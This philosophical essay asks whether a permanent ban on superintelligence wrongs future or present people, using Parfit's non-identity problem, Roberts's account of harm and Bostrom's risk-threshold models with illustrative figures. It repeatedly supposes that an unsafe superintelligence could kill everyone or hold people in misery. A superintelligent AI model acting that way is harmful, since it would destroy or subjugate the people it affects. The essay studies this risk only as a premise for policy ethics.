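# The non-identity problem and whether forgoing superintelligence wrongs future people

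## What is the non-identity problem, and why does a ban on superintelligence raise it?

The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about choices that affect which people will exist. Such a choice can seem wrong because it leads to people having worse lives than other people would have had. But the people with the worse lives would not have existed otherwise, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say whom the choice harmed. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) worked out the puzzle for policies on natural resources in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. A worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task) raises the same puzzle because, over generations, it would change who has children with whom, and when.

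Suppose that governments adopt such a ban around 2030 and never lift it. In 2150 a woman of sixty dies of a disease that superintelligence might have cured. She seems to have a complaint against the people who adopted the ban, because without it she might have lived. But since the cure was only a possibility, it is unclear how much anyone in her position lost because of the ban. It is also unclear whether she, rather than some other woman, would have existed without the ban to receive the cure.

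### How much a ban would forgo

A forgone benefit is a good that people lack but might have had if superintelligence had been built. For a patient in 2150, the forgone chance of a cure is the probability that developers would have built superintelligence safely, times the probability that a world with safe superintelligence would have the cure by then, minus the probability that a world under the ban has it anyway. With invented values of 50%, 90% and 20%, the ban lowers the patient's chance of a cure by 25 percentage points (0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.25). If nobody can build superintelligence safely, the ban doesn't lower that chance at all. Without the ban, the patient might then never have existed, since an unsafe superintelligence could have killed everyone generations earlier.

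People who disagree about bans often disagree about how much benefit a ban would forgo. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a successful superintelligence to bring cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing, and he counts their absence as a heavy loss if it is never built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the case for a ban, accept that delay would ordinarily mean more deaths, though they argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, that a superintelligence built in a rush would kill the same people. If so, banning a near-term attempt forgoes no benefit. A permanent ban would still forgo whatever a slower and more careful project could have achieved.

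### What campaigners have proposed

Strictly speaking, a permanent ban is a worldwide prohibition on building superintelligence that is meant to last forever, while a pause is meant to end. By this definition, the best-known proposals are pauses with no set end date.

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Bloomberg, in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among its backers. By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. The signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. They set no deadline for either condition.

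Yudkowsky and Soares propose a firmer ban in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on their book's website. The parties would undertake not to develop superintelligence by any means, and the treaty would have unlimited duration. It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whether or not it would ever try, so the ban would cover even a benevolent system. Yudkowsky and Soares note that treaties of unlimited duration do not necessarily last forever, and give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019. A state could withdraw from their treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other states could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

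Bostrom remarks that the two authors nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and their own writing supports this. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they say that the alignment problem (roughly, how to build an AI that reliably pursues what its makers want) looks too hard for present-day humans but not fundamentally unsolvable. The remedy they find most promising, though very uncertain, is to enhance the intelligence of many researchers to a step or two beyond Einstein's and give them years or decades to work out how to build a truly aligned superintelligence.

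The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a related draft agreement in November 2025, which the United States and China would sign first. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the signatories would stop large training runs, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, hold a review conference every three years, and use the time to research the safe design of superhuman minds. They would not restrict narrow AI for medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. The more medical progress a ban permits, the better the chance of a cure without superintelligence for the patient in 2150, and the less she has forgone.

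Still, a pause can last longer than intended. Bostrom worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become a "permaban". The officials in charge might keep finding the proposed launch date too soon, or each new cohort of decision-makers might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. Under a tightly enforced global regime, nobody elsewhere would be continuing the work and pressing them to decide. The Yudkowsky and Soares draft could also prolong a pause, because every party must accept an amendment to its main text, so a single government could keep the central prohibition in place. For the woman who dies in 2150, a pause that ends in 2200 is in practice the same as a permanent ban.

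### Harm, wronging and what is bad for no one

To assess the other half of her complaint, the word "I", we need the idea of comparative harm, which means making a person worse off than that same person would otherwise have been. An act can harm people in this way even if they do not exist yet. In his 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked the tank, and they would have escaped the disaster. He has therefore harmed them, and the fact that they were not yet alive does not excuse him.

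Wronging someone is different from harming them, though the two often go together. To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to that particular person, who then has a complaint. In one of Parfit's cases, a surgeon saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a scar on her face. The operation is not worse for the patient, and the surgeon deserves no blame. If she had been awake and refused, the same operation with the same good result could have wronged her by overriding her authority over her own body.

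On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse or bad for some particular person. Jan Narveson's often-repeated version, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse because it contains less of what is good, even if it is worse for no one. Bostrom uses "person-affecting" more narrowly, for a perspective that considers only the interests of people who already exist. The wider sense can also count people who will exist later, but a choice can be bad because of them only if it is bad for at least one of them.

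### Parfit's argument

Parfit compares the lazy technician with a second case, the Risky Policy. A community chooses between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least two centuries. One gives a somewhat higher standard of living over that time but carries risks for the further future. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a catastrophe like the technician's kills and injures thousands of people. This time, however, the choice has also changed who is born. The policies affect the details of everybody's lives, so people marry different partners or conceive at different times, and a child conceived at a different time is a different child. Parfit thinks that after two centuries, nobody alive would have been born if the community had chosen the other policy.

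Depletion has the same structure but involves no accident. A community can either conserve or deplete certain resources. Compared with conservation, depletion will make the quality of life slightly higher for two hundred years and then much lower for many centuries, though life will still be well worth living. The argument that this policy is unobjectionable goes as follows.

1. The people who live long after the choice owe their existence to it. If the community had conserved, other people would have lived instead.
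2. Their lives are worth living.
3. A choice is bad for a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and nobody whose life is worth living is worse off than if she had never existed.
4. So Depletion is bad for none of the people who live long after it.
5. It is not bad for anyone else either, since the people of the first two centuries gain from it.
6. A choice that is bad for no one is not wrong and does not make the outcome worse.
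7. So there is no objection to Depletion.

The third premise does not depend on whether coming into existence can be a benefit, a question Parfit leaves open. Depletion benefits the people who later live if existence can be a benefit, and otherwise leaves them no worse off.

### Which premise to give up

Parfit reports that most people who consider the case reject the conclusion. He rejects it too, because he thinks a great lowering of the quality of life must provide some reason against the policy. Yet every premise seems plausible, and philosophers disagree about which one is wrong. Their choice also determines what they can say about the woman in 2150.

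A few people accept the conclusion. If they are right, depletion is unobjectionable and she has no complaint about the ban. The conclusion is easier to believe about private decisions than public ones. Hardly anyone thinks a couple acted wrongly by having a child together when one of them could have had a happier child with someone else.

Parfit rejects premise 6, the claim that a wrong needs a victim. He defends this with the case of a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child now and gives him a poor start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. She has not made her son worse off, but Parfit still thinks she should have waited, and the reason has to be a comparison between the two possible children. He calls the principle behind this Q: if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, it is worse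 if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Q counts against Depletion without requiring a victim.

Q cannot settle the case of a ban, because the number of people who ever live would almost certainly depend on whether superintelligence is built. Superintelligence might end the human species or allow many more people to live. Parfit wanted a broader principle for such cases, which he called Theory X and had not yet found. The standard impersonal candidate is the total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, whoever has it. Critics object that, on this view, an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes.

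Premise 6 is also false if such choices are wrong because of the character or motives of the people who make them, not because of the consequences. On this view, we would judge a ban by its supporters' motives, and fear of human extinction is at least a respectable one.

Other philosophers hold that there is a victim, so they dispute premise 3. They argue that a choice can harm or wrong a person without leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Parfit tests one version of this argument with the case of a drunk driver. The driver causes a crash in which you lose a leg, and a year later war breaks out and the missing leg saves you from conscription and death. The driver is still to blame. But he could not have known that the injury would save you, whereas people who choose the Risky Policy can know beforehand that it will be worse for nobody, so they are more like the surgeon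 with the unconscious patient. Parfit admits that this comparison is imperfect, since the surgeon's patient gets a compensating benefit and existence may not be one. Anyone who makes this reply on behalf of the woman in 2150 must also explain how the ban harmed or wronged her, since it did not injure her but failed to bring about something that might have saved her.

Others question the role that identity plays in premises 1 and 3. In one sense the girl's decision was worse for "her child", if the phrase covers whichever child she has, and the ban may likewise be worse for "the patient in 2150", whoever that turns out to be. Parfit thinks this relies on an ambiguity. He compares it to a general who always ends up on the winning side by switching sides when he is about to lose, which doesn't show military skill. Another doubt is that any particular person's existence is extremely improbable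 under either policy before the choice is made, so it may be a mistake to credit the bad policy with making her life possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply fits only some of the cases.

### How a ban differs from Depletion

When the same seven steps are applied to a ban, premise 5 becomes doubtful. People already alive when the ban begins will exist either way, and some of them may die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. If the ban leaves them worse off on balance, it harms them in the ordinary comparative sense, and someone with a person-affecting view can object on their behalf without mentioning anybody in 2150. The non-identity problem bears on the rest of the complaint, which concerns people conceived after the ban's effects have changed who is conceived.

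Premise 5 holds for Depletion but not for a ban because the burdens fall on different people. Those who choose Depletion live slightly better and leave the burden to later generations. Those who choose a ban give up possible cures and long lives themselves, in return for a lower risk of extinction, which they share with their descendants. This need not be a sacrifice, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the people who adopt the ban are saving their own lives. Either way, they are not benefiting themselves by burdening later generations.

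Building superintelligence resembles the Risky Policy more closely in one respect, since it offers gains soon and endangers everything afterwards. But the catastrophe might come within a few years and kill people who would exist whether or not superintelligence was built. They would have the same straightforward complaint as the lazy technician's victims.

Under the Risky Policy, later people suffer an actual disaster, but Depletion can withhold an improvement without causing a decline, as a ban would. In the version Parfit calls Lesser Depletion, people more than two centuries from now have a much higher quality of life than people have today, though much lower than it would have been under conservation. They miss an improvement, just as the woman in 2150 does, and Parfit still thinks there is an objection to the policy. He denies that the objection can rest on rights, because he finds it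 implausible that people who are much better off than us have a right to be better off still. The objection therefore has to come from beneficence, the part of morality concerned with doing good.

His reasoning probably applies to the ban too, though the considerations weigh differently. If the same people were going to live whatever we chose, the objection to Lesser Depletion would be that we deny them very great benefits for the sake of small ones to ourselves and our children. Supporters of a ban may also deny later people very great benefits, but they hope to secure everyone's survival. How good an excuse that is depends on how likely superintelligence was to go wrong.

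Parfit's 1983 essay also describes a second fourteen-year-old girl who has a child and gives him a poor start in life, but who knows that an illness will make her sterile within the year. She could not have had a happier child by waiting, so her only alternative was to have no child, and Parfit sees no objection to her choice. People who adopt a ban cannot be sure which of the two girls they resemble. If superintelligence would have been safe, other people could have lived in 2150 with the cure, and the first girl is the right comparison. If it would have killed everyone, nobody would have been alive in 2150, and the woman who dies that year is in the position of the second girl's son.

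## Would a ban change who is born, and is anyone born later worse off?

The woman who dies at sixty in 2150 was conceived around 2089, almost sixty years after the ban took effect. Whether she would have existed without the ban depends on what makes someone the particular person she is, and on how quickly a ban would change the circumstances in which people have children.

### Why the moment of conception matters

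Parfit begins with his Time-Dependence Claim, that none of us would have existed if we had not been conceived when we were. He quotes a woman who likes to wonder who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and replies, "No one". Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm cell out of millions. A child our parents conceived in another year would have grown from different cells and been someone else.

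It is harder to say whether a small difference in timing would have changed who was born. If your mother had conceived from the same egg a few seconds later, a different sperm cell would almost certainly have fertilised it, and the child would have had only some of your genes. Parfit does not want his argument to depend on whether that child would have been you, so he makes the weaker claim that you would not have existed if you had not been conceived within a month of when you were.

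Parfit offers this as a fact about human reproduction, not as a necessary truth. Philosophers disagree about the Origin View, which holds that a person could only have grown from the particular pair of cells she did grow from. Parfit thinks both sides can accept the weakened claim. They can argue about what might have been possible for Immanuel Kant and still agree that, if his parents had not conceived a child that month, he would in fact never have existed.

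Gregory Kavka holds in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* that the slightest difference in the conditions of conception can be enough to produce a different person, and he speaks of the "precariousness" of existence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a split-second delay would very probably result in a different sperm cell fertilizing the egg.

### From a treaty to a conception

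A ban would first change the lives of people who work on AI. An engineer whose laboratory stops training large models takes a job in another city and has a daughter with someone she meets there. Without the ban, she would have stayed and had a different child or none. Electricians who would have wired a data centre wire a hospital instead and come home at a different hour. A couple whose savings were in chip companies lose money and put off having a second baby. In the future without a ban, AI takes over work that people under the ban still do, which changes where those people live and whom they meet.

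A ban could change which children people have even if they have no connection with the industry. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) starts from the long-run effects of everyday actions. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the reasoning with a drive to the grocery store. The drive slightly delays other people on the road, and some of them conceive a child later that day, at 8:41, say, instead of 8:38. By Kavka's standard, this is probably a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. News of a worldwide ban would reach far more people than one car does, and a couple who stay up twenty minutes longer to talk about it may change which child they have.

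Parfit expects such effects to spread like ripples in a pool and to reach every birth within one or two centuries. He asks how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if railways and motor cars had never been invented. Superintelligence would probably change daily life at least as much as railways did, so whether it is built should change who is born at least as quickly.

A ban would change who is born even though it is only one of a huge number of influences. House prices and train timetables also affect who has children with whom, but they don't make the ban's effect negligible. A three-minute delay can change which child a couple has, however many other things also affected their evening. The relevant comparison is between the whole future with the ban and the whole future without it, and before long those futures would contain different people. Governments cannot avoid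 this effect by declining to act, because rejecting a ban settles who will be born just as much as adopting one does.

### An illustration with invented rates

If births continue at roughly the present rate of 132 million a year, or 11 million a month, about 100 million children (9 × 11 = 99) will be born in the nine months after the ban begins. They will already have been conceived by then, so the ban comes too late to affect who those children are.

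For later conceptions, assume that the chance of a couple conceiving the same child with the ban as without it starts at 100% and halves every month. Then the expected number of people conceived after the ban begins who would exist in both futures is

11 million × (the integral of 2^−t from t = 0 to infinity) = 11 million ÷ ln 2 ≈ 16 million,

where t is the time in months since the ban began. Nearly all of them start life in the first year. After two years, the expected number still to come, over the whole of the remaining future, is about one. At a constant birth rate nearly 16 billion people would be born under the ban by 2150, so the 16 million would be about one in a thousand of them.

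Nobody knows the real rate, but the conclusion about distant generations holds across a wide range of rates. If the chance halves every year, about 190 million later-conceived people exist in both futures. If it halves only every five years, the number is about 950 million, and the two futures take about 135 years to reach the point where they share less than one birth a year. That is close to Parfit's estimate of one or two centuries. Even at this slower rate, the woman who dies in 2150 had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of existing in both futures, and a baby born in 2150 has about a 1 in 17 million chance.

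Some people born after the ban would have been born without it too, and the ban can leave them worse off in the ordinary sense. Suppose a couple conceives a girl nine days after the ban begins and would have conceived the same girl without it. If she dies at sixty of a disease that superintelligence would have cured, the ban was worse for her, just as it was for anyone already alive when it began who dies of the same disease. If superintelligence would have killed her when she was four, the ban was much better for her. She could never find out that she would have been born either way, because nobody can observe the future that did not happen, but her inability to prove a loss would not make it any less a loss.

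### Ana and Ben

Two invented people, Ana and Ben, can represent everyone born much later. Ana is born in 2150 under the ban. Ben would have been born in 2150 if there had been no ban and superintelligence had succeeded. They have different parents, and no future contains both of them. The table shows who exists in each of three futures, with numbers based on the monthly rate.

| | Ban | No ban, and superintelligence succeeds | No ban, and superintelligence kills everyone |
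|---|---|---|---|
| People alive when the ban begins | Exist | Exist | Exist, but the catastrophe kills those still living |
| People already conceived (about 100 million) | Exist | Exist | Exist if born before the catastrophe |
| People conceived soon afterwards who are common to the ban and success (about 16 million) | Exist | Exist | Exist if born before the catastrophe |
| Ana | Exists | Never exists | Never exists |
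| Ben | Never exists | Exists | Never exists |

Suppose Ana dies at eighty-five of a disease that Ben would never have had to fear. She can complain of being made worse off only if she would have done better in another future, and her row of the table contains no such future. If superintelligence would have succeeded, Ben would have existed instead of her. And as in the Depletion case, if her life is worth living, she is not worse off than if she had never existed.

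The reason a ban cannot make Ben worse off is simpler. If it goes ahead, Ben never exists, so he has no life that could go worse than it might have gone. We can say how long he would have lived and what he would have enjoyed, but that doesn't describe a loss to anyone. Likewise, if governments reject a ban and superintelligence succeeds, Ben exists and Ana doesn't, and nobody has harmed Ana.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's paper *Staking our future* applies the point to efforts to improve the far future generally. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, raising the average well-being of people in the far future does not increase the well-being of anyone in particular. A policy that led to Ben's world might raise the average a great deal, because people like Ben would exist instead of people like Ana.

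Ana can still believe that Ben's world would have been better than hers. Parfit says that if he were the son of the fourteen-year-old girl in his example, he could accept that it would have been better if his mother had waited and had another child. He would not have to regret his own existence or think it bad in itself. Ana could take the same attitude to the ban, but she would then be comparing two futures rather than complaining that anyone had made her worse off.

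Ana may also owe her existence to the ban in two ways. The ban changed who had children and when, which led to her being conceived. If superintelligence would have killed everyone, the ban also kept her ancestors alive. Only the first way depends on how easily a different person could have been conceived. The second has no parallel in Parfit's Depletion case, because there people survive whichever policy the community chooses.

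### Was Ana ever likely to exist?

The reasoning so far treats Ana's existence under the ban as given and her existence without it as extremely unlikely. That seems natural in 2150, when she already exists. But in 2030, her chance of existing was minute with or without the ban.

In *The Non-identity Fallacy*, Melinda Roberts (2007) calls Depletion and similar cases "can't-expect-better" problems, and claims that the usual reasoning about them shifts between two mistakes in handling the probabilities. In her lottery example, someone steals part of the jackpot just before drawing the winning number. The theft takes 20.73 seconds, and its exact timing helps determine which number comes up. William wins the reduced prize. Without the theft, the draw would have happened at another moment and somebody else would almost certainly have won. William seems to owe his win to the theft, yet Roberts thinks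 it harmed him, because before the draw an honest organiser could have given him the same minute chance of a larger prize.

She therefore judges harm by what could have happened to a person, not only by what would have happened. She has independent grounds for this. Suppose a gunman shoots you in the arm but would otherwise have shot you in the heart. You are better off than you would have been, but he has still harmed you, because he could have left you alone.

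For Ana, the argument compares her expected well-being under the two policies as of 2030. Let q be her chance of existing, given that humanity survives to 2150, and assume the ban doesn't change q. We can measure well-being crudely in years of good life and count never existing as zero, as Roberts does. Ana lives 85 years under the ban, and would live 300 in a world where superintelligence had succeeded. If success were certain without the ban, her expected well-being would be 85q with the ban and 300q without it. Although q is tiny, it multiplies both figures and doesn't affect which is larger, so on this view the ban would be worse for Ana after all.

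This result depends on the risk of extinction. Suppose superintelligence succeeds with probability s and otherwise kills everyone, while humanity is sure to survive under the ban. Ana's expected well-being is then 300sq without the ban and 85q with it, so the ban is better for her if s is below about 28%. Without the ban, her expected well-being is 150q if s is 50%, but only 60q if s is 20%.

Roberts might not accept even the first of these verdicts against the ban. Her notes discuss fertility treatment that occasionally causes a birth defect. She says the treatment does not harm a child whose life is worth living if it makes that child's existence more likely than any alternative that looks better for the child. A ban that prevents extinction similarly makes Ana's existence more likely, doubling her chance when s is 50%. But Roberts also says, in defending her verdict on Depletion, that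 one may legitimately appeal to how much better a person's life would be in the futures where she exists. This would let a longer life make up for a lower chance of existing, as the arithmetic above assumes.

The ban also differs from Roberts's cases in how much control the people choosing have over the outcome. A community can conserve resources if it decides to, and the lottery organiser can refrain from stealing. Governments can permit an attempt at superintelligence, but they cannot ensure that it succeeds. If building it safely is too hard for anyone, no policy open to governments would have led to a future in which Ana has the cures. By Roberts's test, they have not harmed Ana, however good her life with them would have been.

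Her general argument has critics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Greene, Smilansky and Harney among them. One objection is that the harm it identifies is so small that hardly anyone who objects to Depletion, or to a ban, has it in mind. Suppose q is one in a trillion trillion, which is surely generous for someone born 120 years after the choice. With s at 50%, the ban reduces Ana's expected good life by 65q years, or about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Ten billion people with the same loss would together lose about twenty millionths of a second.

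Roberts has a possible answer. She notes that one could measure the harm by the difference in actual well-being instead of expected well-being, and she leaves the choice open. Ana's loss would then be 215 years. But this measure calculates her loss from a future that had almost no chance of containing her, and anyone who uses it has to explain why so improbable a life should set the standard for her loss.

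Another objection is that we can compare Ana's two lives only if she exists in both futures. If her chance of existing is one in a trillion trillion in each, and the two chances are independent, the chance that she exists in both is one in a trillion trillion trillion trillion. Perhaps no one who could exist under the ban could also exist without it. Roberts would reply that the laws of physics don't rule out an overlap. Her argument is easiest to accept when a couple could have refused a wicked contract and still conceived the same child at the same moment. For Ana, the same child would have to be conceived in every generation of her ancestors since 2030, in a world that superintelligence has transformed.

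I think one can grant Roberts her point about hindsight without getting much of a complaint for Ana.

Any particular person born later had only a tiny chance of existing, whether or not governments banned superintelligence, so little was at stake for her in particular when they chose.

### Does a different conception have to mean a different person?

Other philosophers question whether a person's identity depends on her origin. If Ana could have grown from other cells, perhaps she would have existed without the ban, under another name and with other parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such proposals.

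Wrigley (2012) rejects a strict genetic account of identity and uses David Lewis's counterpart theory. In this theory, what could have happened to Ana depends on what happens to her counterparts, who are people in other possible worlds who resemble her in the ways that matter. They need not share her genes. If Ben counts as Ana's counterpart, then in a sense she could have had his 300 years, and the ban is worse for her. Meacham (2012) also uses counterparts and hopes they can resolve the whole range of problems about population.

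Dasgupta (2018) finds an ambiguity in the word "person". Where we see one child, he thinks there are many entities, which differ in what could have happened to them. One could have grown only from the cells it actually grew from, while another could have had a different origin. The argument that Ana has no complaint uses two claims: that a wrong choice must be bad for a particular person, and that a choice is bad for a person only if she would have existed without it. Dasgupta suggests that each claim may be true of some entity, but that no single entity makes both true. If so, we cannot combine them to conclude that nobody has a complaint.

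A theory could imply that Ana would have existed without the ban, but we would also need a reason to believe it. In the encyclopedia's example, my father never meets my mother, and his first child is very different from me and born at a very different time. Most of us would say that child could not have been me. Ana and Ben have even less in common, since they need not share even one parent. A theory that matches Ana with Ben also may not explain the wrong by what happened to Ana. If what matters is that somebody in 2150 could have had a better life, the objection to the ban looks impersonal, even if we use Ana's name to state it.

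The encyclopedia also covers Tim Mulgan, a rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the moral code that would do the most good if most people internalized it. He suggests that the best code would include two natural mistakes: that the same people will exist whatever we choose, and that a choice cannot be wrong unless it is worse for someone. The mistakes roughly cancel out, and the code condemns Depletion. Someone raised on this code might likewise think of "the people of 2150" as a fixed group who either get the cures or go without. Whether the code should also condemn a ban would depend on how dangerous superintelligence is.

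All these proposals work only if the other future contains someone to identify Ana with or compare her to. If superintelligence would have succeeded, there are billions of candidates, including Ben. But if it would have killed everyone, no one is left to fill that role, so Ana would not have existed on any theory of what makes her Ana.

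## What would people already alive lose?

In a hypothetical case, Ruth is eighty when the ban begins and her grandson Leo is twenty. They exist with or without the ban, so the puzzle about Ana doesn't arise for them, and the ban harms them if it leaves them worse off. How much they lose depends on what superintelligence would have given them and how likely it was to kill them.

### What superintelligence might offer them

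About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and other medical causes. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease has destroyed, killing every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy, and restoring worn joints and clogged arteries to a youthful state. He also expects superintelligence to bring great material abundance and to make people of every age safer by helping to avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

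To estimate how much longer people could live, Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation therapies hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy young adult. In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year. At a constant 0.07%, the average person would live roughly another 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). Bostrom calls this conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections, or let people upload their minds and keep backup copies. The estimate assumes that medicine can abolish ageing and is not evidence that it can.

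Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a comparable forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the essay centres on the idea that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Amodei thought AI capable of this might arrive as soon as late 2026, or perhaps a few years later. His company is trying to build such AI, which is a reason to treat his forecast with some caution.

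We can't infer much about gains on this scale from AI's record in medicine so far. Its best-known contribution is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists decide which drugs to make, but they still have to make them and test whether they help patients.

That last step is slow. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Superintelligence might shorten the wait by designing better drugs and trials. But it takes about thirty years to observe whether a therapy keeps people healthy for thirty years, so regulators would have to wait or accept indirect evidence.

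Suppose the therapies arrive ten years after a successful launch. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die in those ten years, and a ban would not deprive them of any treatment they would have lived to receive. Ruth may well be one of them, since an eighty-year-old can expect roughly eight more years. If she dies at eighty-eight, the launch will have exposed her to the risk of extinction without curing her of anything. Leo would probably live to benefit. The old have the most to gain from a fast launch only if the treatments also come fast.

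We also have to subtract whatever medicine would achieve under the ban, which might still permit narrow medical AI, as MIRI's draft agreement does. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing therapies could come from specialised AI or from research without AI, and he finds this more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. A permanent ban would set no limit on the time available for that research. This is a serious consideration for Leo, who can expect to live until about 2090, though Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough and nobody can reliably estimate one.

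### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. He gets this by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73. A launch carries some risk, x, of killing everyone at once, and if it succeeds the average person has 1,400 years left. So a launch raises life expectancy if

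(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general condition for a launch to raise life expectancy, adjusted for quality of life, is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here

- x is the probability that a launch kills everyone immediately;
- m₀ is the fraction of people who die each year without superintelligence;
- m₁ is the fraction who die each year after a successful launch;
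- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence;
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the yearly death rate never changes, average remaining life is one divided by that rate. Never launching is therefore worth q₀ ÷ m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁ ÷ m₁. Comparing the two and rearranging gives the condition. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and equal quality, the threshold is again 97%.

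The highest acceptable risk of death is this high almost entirely because people could gain so many years. Since 1,400 years is 35 times 40, a 1-in-35 chance of living another 1,400 years gives the same expected lifespan as a certain 40. If superintelligence instead cured some diseases but didn't stop ageing, so that people had 60 years left rather than 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each of those years were also twice as good, it would rise to 67%. But if people found the new world so bewildering that a year in it was worth half as much to them, the 60 years would be worth only 30 present ones, and no risk would be worth taking.

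The model also assumes that everyone gets the therapies if the launch succeeds. If only one survivor in ten gets them and the rest live as long as they do now, the average after a successful launch is 176 years (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40) and the threshold falls to 77%. The average doesn't show that nine people in ten would then be risking their lives for a benefit that goes to someone else.

The formula also can't represent an outcome worse than death, because both quality weights have to be positive. A superintelligence that can keep people alive for centuries could presumably keep them alive in misery, perhaps as subjects of whoever controls it. If a year of misery is as bad as a good year is good, and such a life also lasts 1,400 years, each percentage point of risk of misery counts as much as two points of extinction risk. Someone who thinks this outcome has a 30% probability could then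 accept an extinction risk of at most 37%.

### Impatience and fear of losing what one has

Bostrom relaxes several of the assumptions. Many people care less about years in the distant future than about the next few, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a good year a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a good year now, so discounting shrinks the value of a very long life far more than that of an ordinary one. With a discount rate of ρ and equal quality of life, the threshold becomes 1 − (m₁ + ρ) ÷ (m₀ + ρ). At a 3% discount rate, it is 44% for the average person, less than half the original figure.

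People are also reluctant to risk the life they have for a longer one. Bostrom remarks that few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. He models this reluctance by giving each extra year slightly less value than the one before, so that a life of L years is worth L raised to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means more caution. He takes a typical γ of 0.26 from studies in health economics.

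This is fairly mild caution. Someone with a γ of 0.26 rejects the coin flip but would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double her remaining years. With a γ of 0.9 she would accept about 7%, and plenty of people would surely refuse even that. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which launching now is better than never launching for Ruth, Leo and the average person. The 97% figure is Bostrom's, and the others come from applying his assumptions to more cases.

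| | Ruth (8 years left) | Average person (40 years left) | Leo (60 years left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success gives 1,400 years | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 71% | 33% | 25% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 80% | 44% | 34% |
| 1,400 years, γ = 0.26 | 98% | 93% | 90% |
| 1,400 years, γ = 0.9 | 40% | 30% | 27% |

In the first row, Ruth and Leo have nearly the same interests because they could each gain 1,400 years and every year counts equally. The 8 years Ruth would lose and the 60 Leo would lose are both tiny by comparison. Under more modest assumptions, Leo has much more to lose, and a 50% risk can be worth taking for Ruth but not for him.

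Better medicine under the ban would also lower these thresholds. If it raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 100, the undiscounted threshold would still be as high as 93%, but with discounting at 3% it would fall from 44% to 23%. A better quality of life after a launch would raise the thresholds. If life were twice as good, the discounted threshold would rise from 44% to 72%.

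So the level of risk above which existing people gain from a ban varies from person to person. Somebody who expects a very long life after success and values its last century as much as its first should object to a ban unless the danger is extreme. Somebody more impatient or cautious could welcome one at a risk of 30% or 40%. But every figure in the table is at least 25%. If the danger is only a few per cent, a permanent ban is a real loss to Ruth, Leo and nearly everyone else now alive, provided the benefits are anywhere near as large as Bostrom supposes.

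### A permanent ban compared with a pause

Besides launching superintelligence at once or never, people could launch it after a delay. In a second model, Bostrom assumes that researchers make it safer during the delay, reducing the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Some people die before the launch, but the launch is less likely to kill the rest.

Suppose the risk begins at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year. An immediate launch gives the average person an expected 700 years of life, while a permanent ban gives her 40. The best policy is to wait a little over nine years, until the risk is about 19%, which gives her around 910. In this example, even a person who thinks a launch today would be reckless has a strong interest in the pause being temporary.

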